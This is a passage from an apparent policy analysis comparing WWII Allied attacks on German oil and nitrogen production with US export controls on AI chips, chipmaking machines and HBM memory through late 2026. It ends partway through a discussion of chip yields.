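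It is less clear how close Leuna was to recovery at the end. The Oil Division wrote that the plant could have returned to 70% of normal output in a few months, but its own log gives an estimate of ten months to reach 60 to 70%. Either way, the Allies had kept the plant shut by bombing it repeatedly rather than by destroying it.

The Air University History Office's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production* describes how Allied staff followed the repairs in aerial photographs and ordered a new attack when a plant was nearly ready. Speer put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of repairs, with first claim on men and materials. By late autumn Geilenberg had 350,000 people repairing plants or building new ones underground. Parramore reports that Geilenberg's crews could restore a plant in six to eight weeks, and that the bombers then put it out of action again within another two or three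 weeks.

### Less fuel, fewer explosives and no fertilizer

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey gives these figures for output before and after the attacks.

| Product, tons a month | Before the attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel from synthetic plants | 310,000 | 17,000 (September 1944) |
| Aviation petrol from synthetic plants | 175,000 | 5,000 (September 1944) |
| Synthetic nitrogen | 75,000 | 20,000 (end of 1944) |
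| Synthetic rubber | about 12,000 (wartime peak) | 2,000 (end of 1944) |

The Air University History Office mistakenly treats the fall in synthetic fuel as a fall in all German petroleum products. Parramore puts September's output of all refined fuels at 281,000 tons, about a third of April's. Refineries and coke works were still producing some motor fuel and diesel, but the synthetic plants made almost all the aviation petrol.

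From May onwards, Germany used more oil than it produced, and its stocks were almost gone after six months. The air force cut pilot training, which made the next raids easier. When the army attacked in the Ardennes in December, it did not have enough fuel and counted on capturing Allied supplies. The rubber shortage had less effect, and the Survey found no sign that it had limited the army or war production before the war ended.

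Nitrogen followed the pattern of the First World War at first. Farms had received 54% of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year. The government planned to give them 25% the following year, then decided to give them nothing. This protected explosives for some months, but it could not make up for so large a loss. If the other 46% of the earlier supply went to munitions and industry, they had been using

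0.46 × 75,000 = 34,500 tons a month.

By the end of 1944, total output of 20,000 tons covered only 58% of that. Leuna's ammonia production averaged 7% of capacity during the campaign, which accounted for about a third of the fall in output.

Explosives production then fell steeply. The loss of methanol made this worse, because factories needed it to make hexogen, a more powerful explosive than TNT. Eventually they stopped making hexogen. They also mixed inert rock salt into shell fillings to stretch the supply of explosives. Anti-aircraft crews received orders to fire only at planes attacking the site they were guarding, and only if they were sure of a hit.

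Fertilizer withheld in the 1944–45 season would have reduced the 1945 harvest, which came after Germany's surrender, so the people affected were living under Allied occupation. A few weeks before the surrender, the authorities diverted nitrogen from ammunition back to farms. Speer said he made this decision himself because he knew the war was lost and wanted to protect the next crop. He was a prisoner when he said this, and he had good reason to present himself favorably.

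The Allies bombed Leuna for its petrol and stopped its ammonia production by accident. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, says in its chapter *Mission Accomplished* that intelligence officers made a serious mistake by not seeing how closely the oil, chemical and rubber industries were connected. The chapter suggests that a deliberate attack on nitrogen and methanol, begun earlier, might have been far more decisive.

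### Why the ball-bearing raids failed

The American raids of 1943 on the Schweinfurt ball-bearing works had looked just as promising, but they hardly affected German arms production. On 17 August about 200 bombers badly damaged the works, and September production was 35% of its earlier level. But 36 of the bombers did not return. In a second raid, on 14 October, German fighters and guns brought down about 60 of nearly 230 bombers. The Americans could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

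The Germans used the pause to change their designs and move production elsewhere, drawing on large stocks in the meantime. They could move production because the bombs had damaged the buildings more than the machine tools inside. Output fell by 40 to 50% that winter, and *Mission Accomplished* attributes most of the fall to the dispersal itself. But the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that bearing output was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944.

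Bearings and synthetic oil, Mancur Olson's two examples, differed partly in how much Germany had to spare. Harrison and Voth note that its supply of bearings was more than adequate before the raids, whereas fuel had been tight throughout the war. The equipment for making bearings was also easier to move. A lorry could carry a lathe to another town, but a hydrogenation plant needed its own gasworks, power station and water supply, and the underground plants that Geilenberg started were unfinished when the war ended.

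The timing of the raids mattered at least as much as the type of plant, as an attack on the synthetic rubber works at Hüls in the Ruhr shows. Like Leuna, Hüls was a large chemical plant that could not be moved. On 22 June 1943, 89 tons of bombs exploded inside it, almost the same weight as at Leuna on 12 May 1944. Hüls shut down for a month but returned to full production after about seven months because the bombers left it alone. It did not lose much of its output again until 1944, when raids on two fuel plants cut off its gas.

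By then the Americans had long-range fighters to escort their bombers, so they could go back. They also had far more bombs. The Allies aimed about 220,000 tons at oil targets in the last year of the war, against about 12,000 tons at ball bearings in the whole war. This difference weakens the comparison between Schweinfurt and Leuna that Olson's argument relies on. A campaign eighteen times as heavy might have seriously harmed bearing production as well, though plain bearings and movable machines would still have helped the Germans.

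### Lost oilfields and broken railways

Robert Pape and John Mosier have argued that Germany ran short of fuel because Soviet armies captured the Romanian oilfields in August 1944, not because of the bombing. Parramore credits the bombing. He is a retired American air force officer who works on the service's doctrine, so he has a professional interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it. Output from the synthetic plants had already fallen by two-thirds in June. Raids on the refineries at Ploesti in Romania had also cut their production from 186,000 tons a month to 81,000 in May. The loss of Romania made the shortage permanent by removing the only large alternative to the synthetic plants.

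The effects of bombing the railways are harder to separate from those of the attacks on oil. Harrison and Voth report a British comparison of 31 German railway districts in 1944. Shipments collapsed in the 23 that the Allies bombed and held steady in the rest, and arms production fell a month or two after rail traffic did. Nobody has comparable evidence for oil. The bombing of the railways was probably the main reason the war economy as a whole broke down, while the raids on oil grounded the air force and stranded the tanks. Some of the ammunition missing at the front in 1945 may have been held up on the railways.

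The German army was also retreating on two fronts by the time the shortages reached it. Harrison and Voth argue that civilians had absorbed most of the earlier damage by giving up goods and labour, and that by 1944 they had little left to give. If the Allies had been able to carry out the same raids in 1942, they would have hit an economy with more slack and an army that still held most of Europe.

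A single round of attacks would probably have failed even in 1944, because Germany had about six months of oil in stock and a plant took only six to eight weeks to repair. The Allies attacked again every few weeks, so repairs had to start over while the stocks kept shrinking. The concentration of production helped the Allies only because they could reach the plants and keep them shut. A naval blockade could not have stopped Leuna's ammonia production, because the plant used German coal, air and water from the river Saale.

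## American controls on selling and renting AI chips, 2022 to 2026

In peacetime the United States uses export licences, rather than force, to limit China's access to AI chips. American law requires a company to get a licence from BIS before sending a listed AI chip abroad. BIS has changed the chips, countries and buyers covered by the rules several times, and some of the changes loosened the rules. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could ship to it in China.

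### Thresholds, destinations and headquarters

BIS identifies AI chips mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different speed.

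| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations a second, trillions | TPP | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Made for China, controlled since October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Made for China after October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Eligible for licences to China since January 2026 |
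| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Not eligible |

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends first on its destination. The rules are strictest for Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia and Iran.

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in one of those places, wherever it operates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

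Nvidia's chips come from fabs in Taiwan, and an ordinary export law would not cover a shipment from Taiwan to China. BIS covers it with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licence requirements to goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or machines, as every advanced fab does. This lets the United States restrict trade between other countries, which Britain could do only where its warships could sail, but the rule still depends on companies obeying it.

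### From the first controls to the H200 licences

The rule of October 2022 covered chips with a processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, an A100 with a slower connection. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that BIS put too much weight on connection speed, which makers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. BIS also underestimated how far a buyer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

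In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. The new rule covered the A800 and also the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, which suits it to running trained models. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20 as well, and in July it relented.

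In January 2025, in its last days, President Joe Biden's administration issued the much broader AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes three tiers of countries, each treated differently. For most countries in the middle tier, the rule set a national ceiling equal to about 50,000 H100s by 2027. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters would also have needed a licence for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

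The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months. This caused confusion because the rule had rewritten older requirements that the government still wanted to keep. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. BIS also said that "bona fide operators" of data centres could go on using their chips. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that BIS did not define the phrase.

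Sales to China itself became easier in January 2026. BIS had normally refused licences for chips as powerful as the H200, but it agreed to consider applications case by case. The policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a limit on memory speed, which included the H200 but not the B200. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, exporters had to show that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers and that production for China would not take up factory capacity needed for American orders. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that sending them through the United States let the government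 collect a 25% tariff.

Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers received 600,000 H200s, Chinese customers could receive 300,000, or a third of the combined total. American companies were also buying B200s and later chips that China could not get, so the cap allowed China less than half as much new computing power as the United States. But it was more generous than anything BIS had allowed for a chip of this class since 2023.

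### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS had a legal reason not to restrict chip rentals. It decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give BIS clear authority over such services, but the Senate still had to pass it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) and the legal news site Mondaq.

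The administration acted first, releasing BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November. It restricts the supply of chips to data centres that will rent them out to the wrong customers, but does not treat renting as an export.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If an operator starts serving such customers later, the change of use requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Exporters and operators must check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly, since a Chinese company could rent through a front company.

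Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's detailed guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. In H100s or H200s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 760 chips,

or about 330 B200s. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on 760 H100s would take more than ten years, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. So the threshold is low enough to prevent the training of a large model at any one site. BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, those that share work over a network as a single system. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a model but quite a good way to run one, because each site can answer its own users.

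The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made products. American export law usually exempts a foreign-made product if only a small share of its parts are American. BIS has removed that exemption for this control, so an operator cannot argue that the American chips are only a minor part of a foreign server. The remote-access control does not cover HBM on its own.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Straits Times, 2026), Garekar expects a two-tier market, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google free to import chips that local competitors need permission to buy. The exemption applies only to the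 five-country licence, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia is still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Only this requirement has a 90-day deadline, although Garekar wrote that the whole rule would start after 90 days. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, and its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

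Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees, are exempt. BIS considers them harmless. The exemption may be hard to police, because a chip can switch from ranking videos to running a chatbot, and only the operator and the customer know which it is doing.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign fabs and formally repeals the diffusion rule. The repeal removes the unenforced control on model weights, so BIS narrowed its rules on AI models in 2026.

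Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. The rule's legal basis is also stronger for new shipments than for chips that reached Malaysia years ago and have not moved since. BIS can still put pressure on the owners of those older chips, because they will want newer ones.

BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. Four days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for sales to China, had resigned after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars'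 worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and rented computing power to Chinese technology firms. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating the company, which says it complies with all laws.

### Sales after the rule

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped selling AI chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping the licensed chips, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The chips had brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The government was still willing to consider licences under its January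 policy when Nvidia stopped selling.

The Chinese government had also been discouraging purchases. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and in September it told large companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for China. Early in 2026 officials held up imports of the H200 before approving some. China wanted its own chipmakers to have customers, and it had reason to distrust a supply that the US government could stop at any time. Even so, $2.4 billion in one quarter suggests that Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips when their government let them buy.

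At about $30,000 a chip, that sum would buy 80,000 H200s. The price is an assumption, since buyers pay for whole servers and negotiate discounts.

On 5 December, BIS's website still listed the November rule and answers to common questions about it, but no amendment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### How many chips leaked

Chinese companies quickly found ways around the first controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that rented Nvidia A100s through third parties, and SenseTime, which was accused of buying banned parts through intermediaries.

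Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so all estimates rest on indirect evidence. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, used press reports and similar clues to estimate that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000. Smuggling at the low end of that range would be a minor problem for the ban, but at the high end it would mean that the ban had largely failed to stop buyers willing to pay extra.

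Court cases show that the low end is probably too low. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that a Texas company and its partners had exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought servers worth about $2.5 billion. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At a server price of $40,000 per chip, that is almost 13,000 chips, more than the think tank's low estimate for the whole of 2024. These are allegations, and they concern a later year, but smuggling is unlikely to have grown from almost nothing to that scale in a few months.

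In one three-month period, sales of H200 chips to China under American licenses reached 80,000, more than half the median estimate for a full year of smuggling. The H200s were also newer than many of the smuggled chips, so the licensed sales probably supplied China with more computing power in that period than smuggling did.

Rentals are harder to count because most of them were legal. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), another Reuters report, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the diffusion rule went unenforced. At $40,000 a chip, including the server, each billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips. The reports do not show how much of that capacity Chinese customers used, so these figures cannot give a total for rentals.

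One deal gives a sense of scale. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to a data centre in Indonesia whose intended customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai company. Their combined TPP would be at least

2,300 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million,

almost seven times the new threshold. Under the November rule, the exporter would have needed a licence because of the customer, and another because of the country.

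The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. That seems right for the period before November. Renting was cheaper and safer than smuggling, the supplier repaired the machines, and the customer did not need to find electricity for them. The weakness of renting was that the chips stayed in countries where the United States could put pressure on their owners.

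### What an inspector can see

Rented computing poses the same problem for inspectors as the Dutch food trade did in 1915, because the imported goods never have to leave the third country. The chips stay in Malaysia, and China receives only the results of the computing.

BIS relies on what exporters and licence applicants tell it. It can send officers to check that the servers are where the buyer said they would be, but it has few of them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security reported that a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the buyers set up thousands of dummy servers to show visiting auditors.

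AI chips are also much easier to hide than nitrate. A server with eight H200s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 80,000 chips in their servers weigh around 1,300 tonnes. German explosives makers needed 20,000 tonnes of nitrate in November 1914 alone. A smuggler could move a few thousand chips in a handful of cargo flights.

Data centres are harder to hide than the chips. If all 80,000 H200s were running, the processors alone would draw 56 megawatts, enough to show up in electricity contracts and in satellite photographs of cooling equipment. But photographs don't show who the customers are. The operator knows more because it bills them, so BIS now makes operators and exporters responsible for checking customers. Britain similarly relied on merchants' records because it could not search every ship.

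Like the Allies' quotas on neutral imports, the diffusion rule's national ceilings avoided the need to trace each shipment. A middle-tier country could have passed on only as many chips as its quota let in, even if inspections were poor. But the ceilings also restricted friendly countries whose companies had no Chinese customers, and those countries objected, as did Nvidia. The narrower November rule leaves honest buyers in most countries alone, but it requires BIS to find out who the customers are.

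Governments in the region have their own interests, as the neutrals did during the blockade. Singapore said it was studying the rule and would not condone companies that use the country to evade other countries' laws. Its investigation of Super Micro and others concerns possible false declarations about who the servers were for. According to Garekar, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that American investigators gave it little help. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, but it needs those countries' police and company registers to discover it.

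### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would require AI chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere other than its intended destination.

One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds comes from a chip no farther away than

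d = 300 × t / 2 kilometres.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The chip therefore cannot be in Hainan, the large island at the southern end of China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Signals in glass fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance would be shorter still. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

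The test is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, and an ordinary network delay would hide the difference between a chip there and one across the border. The method also requires trusted servers near every large group of customers. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, a machine in Malaysia can respond in place of the chip in China. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip so that it never responds. The exporter would then suspect a problem, but a chip may also stop responding because it has broken or because its owner runs a secure site.

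Location checks would have been useful against the alleged dummy servers, since a plastic copy cannot sign a message. But they do not address remote access, because a chip in Johor that passes the check may be running anyone's work. The checks therefore help enforce the older controls on shipping but not the new control on renting. Operators could report large customers, but BIS would learn only the names those customers gave.

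Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing location software that customers could choose to install. The company has opposed building a remote off switch into its chips, because customers would fear that hackers or the American government could use it. American proposals for tracking gave Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips even before any such device existed. Chinese officials cited the proposals when they summoned Nvidia over the H20 and questioned whether the chip was safe.

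### The precedent of CoCom

The Western allies had faced most of these problems in the Cold War. From 1950 until 1994 they coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods, and each enforced the lists under its own law. CoCom had no founding treaty, and any member could veto an exception to the controls.

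Some of the worst leaks went through member countries. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled the machines. The exporters described the machines as simpler models that the rules allowed. Western governments found out only when an employee of a trading company told CoCom. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, though the Soviet navy had already been making them quieter before the machines arrived.

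In 1972, the United States approved the sale to the Soviet Union of 164 precision grinders for making miniature ball bearings. Critics later argued that the bearings had improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. It is unclear how much the machines mattered, because Soviet engineers had other ways to make bearings, as the Germans had after the Allies bombed Schweinfurt.

The Soviet Union also copied computers it could not buy. Its engineers modelled a family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and the first of them appeared about eight years later. Spies and middlemen could supply samples and manuals, but not a steady flow of thousands of machines with spare parts and repairs, which the controls still blocked. The Soviet computer industry stayed years behind, but central planning was at least partly to blame.

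A laboratory can study a single smuggled H100, but it needs many thousands of chips to train a leading model. A control on chips for data centres could therefore still work reasonably well if 5% of the desired quantity leaked through, although the same leak could completely defeat a control on a weapon design.

CoCom's lists shrank in the mid-1950s, when European members wanted more trade, but grew again as computers spread. Fixed performance limits soon covered ordinary office machines, because commercial products improved faster than the committee revised its lists. In 1976 an American advisory panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, recommended focusing controls on manufacturing know-how instead of finished goods. Officials then had to list technologies as well as products, and the Pentagon's catalogue of critical technologies reached hundreds of pages. An official who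 left something off the list risked being blamed for a later leak, while keeping it on hurt exporters.

The RTX 4090 is a recent example of this. BIS has added limits on density, memory, headquarters and now customers, each to close a loophole in an earlier one. It can add limits faster than CoCom could because it does not need other governments to agree. But when Japan's government learned what Toshiba Machine had done, it prosecuted the company under Japanese export law, which included the CoCom controls, whereas Singapore is not obliged to enforce American chip controls.

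### China's share of AI computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. It gathered public reports of individual computer clusters and added up the performance of their chips. It thought the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so China's real share could have been several percentage points higher or lower. The figures also predate the H200 licences.

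These figures count chips by location, so an H100 that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. Chinese AI companies therefore had more computing power than China's 15% share suggests, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much more.

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of what the controls did. The company said in late 2023 that China and the other places under the new restrictions had been contributing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had reached 25% of world computing power and every other country's share had shrunk in proportion, the American share would have been

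75 × 75 / 85 ≈ 66%.

The gap between the two countries would then have been 41 percentage points instead of 60, so on that assumption the controls account for about a third of the 60-point gap. If the figure were 20% instead of 25%, they would account for about a sixth.

This estimate is crude. The earlier revenue share already included chips weakened for China, which pushes the estimate down. It also includes sales to other restricted countries, which pushes the estimate up. The estimate also assumes that Chinese companies would have kept up with the American boom in spending. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese buyers, announced in February 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. The controls may have caused part of that difference, because a company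 that cannot get good chips has less reason to build data centres.

The controls have since become more important to Nvidia's business in China. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025. Its licensed sales to China a year later were $2.4 billion, which is less than 5% of that earlier total and presumably an even smaller share of revenue at the time. China's share had previously been 20 to 25%. Washington's rules and Beijing's discouragement both contributed to the fall, but it is not possible to tell from the sales figures how much each contributed. Those figures also exclude the data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad, the largest of which will need licences from 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese customers.

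## Controls on chipmaking machines and memory, and what China has put in their place

If China could make enough good AI chips itself, it would not need to smuggle them in or rent them from abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have therefore restricted sales of the machines that make chips. The United States has also restricted sales of HBM, the stacked memory that nearly every leading AI chip needs.

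Chipmaking machines are harder to replace and to smuggle than chips. A smuggled chip works in any suitable server, but an EUV lithography machine is about as big as a bus and prints usable chips only if engineers from its maker, ASML, install it, tune it and keep repairing it. ASML sells a few dozen a year and knows where each one is.

### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

A chip's layers consist largely of closely spaced lines, and the spacing limits how many switches fit on the chip. The finest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

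p = λ / (2 × NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light reaches the wafer. The older immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises their NA to 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nanometres. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and usually have an NA of 0.33, so theirs is about 20. Fabs do not quite reach either limit in practice.

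The machine's laser hits about 50,000 tin droplets a second. One pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. About ten mirrors guide this light to the mask, which carries the pattern, and on to the wafer. Each mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light, and so does the mask, which is a mirror too. After eleven reflections,

0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%

of the light is left. The source must therefore be extremely bright, or the machine will print too few wafers to pay for itself. The wafer moves at high speed during all this, and each new layer has to land within a nanometre or two of the right place.

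### Why ASML has no competitor

Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which makes the light sources. ASML's contracts forbid its main suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else, so a rival would have to develop a second set of suppliers as well as the machine itself.

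ASML shipped its first EUV test machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that the head of its EUV division called them "one team". Canon and Nikon, ASML's Japanese competitors, never managed to sell a commercial EUV machine.

Much of what ASML's engineers know is not written down. People in China's EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Unwritten knowledge also made it hard for Britain to copy the Haber-Bosch process.

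ASML also had 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines in 2024, and Nikon had the rest. Chinese fabs already own many of these machines but still need ASML's engineers and spare parts. The Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that a ban on servicing would hurt China more than a ban on new sales, because chipmaking tools degrade quickly.

### How memory makers build HBM

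HBM makers start with ordinary memory chips and grind them until they are thinner than a hair. They etch thousands of tiny holes through each chip, fill the holes with copper, and bond eight, twelve or more chips into a stack. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If 99% of layers are good, 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work, but if only 95% are good, 54% of stacks will work.

Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix sold more than half of it in 2025. Making HBM does not require anything as difficult as an EUV machine, and more companies could learn to do it. But a newcomer needs good memory chips and a lot of practice at stacking them.

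### What the rules forbid

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. It stopped the first sale at the last minute in 2019 under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It began requiring export licences for advanced DUV machines in 2023, and Evertiq reported that it later extended the requirement to two older models, the 1970i and the 1980i.

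| Product | Suppliers | Rules for China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Dutch government allows no sales |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML 98.7%, Nikon 1.3% (2024) | Dutch or Japanese licence for listed models |
| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Mainly American and Japanese firms, with Chinese firms growing | American licence for advanced fabs, Japanese licence for listed tools |
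| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all | American licence since December 2024, including for Korean memory |

Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The Japanese, Dutch and American rules differ. Van Gerven (2026) explains in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that ASML needs a licence to ship its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies, but can still sell to others. The Netherlands also lets ASML service machines in China, whereas the United States bars American firms from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs.

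The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, is meant to close these gaps. It would give allies 150 days to adopt the American restrictions. If they refused, the United States would apply its own law to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill covers all immersion DUV machines and would end the servicing of those already in China. Supporters have tied it to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego has said it is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

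The Dutch government opposes the bill and has called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). It also has a financial interest, because China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. China's share is already shrinking. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) puts it at 14% of ASML's machine sales in the second quarter of 2026.

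### Advanced chips from older machines

Chinese fabs make their best chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has reached the third version of what it calls a 7-nanometre process (a trade name, not the size of anything on the chip). Ahmad and Wagner (2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*) took apart a Huawei phone processor made with this process and found lines only 32.5 nanometres apart.

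An immersion machine cannot print lines closer than 71 nanometres in one exposure. Doubling the number of lines would reduce the spacing to about 36 nanometres at best, so SMIC has to double them twice. It first prints lines 130 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film and dissolves the lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. It then repeats the process on the walls, which turns each printed line into four.

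This packs switches as densely as N6, a process TSMC introduced in 2020 that uses EUV for some layers. But the extra steps add cost and more chances for error, as Tom's Hardware points out. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* says SMIC's chips are still much less dense than the 5-nanometre chips of TSMC and Samsung.

A process that works for phones may not work for AI chips, which are several times as large. If flaws fall at random, the share of chips without any flaw is

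Y = e^(−A × D),

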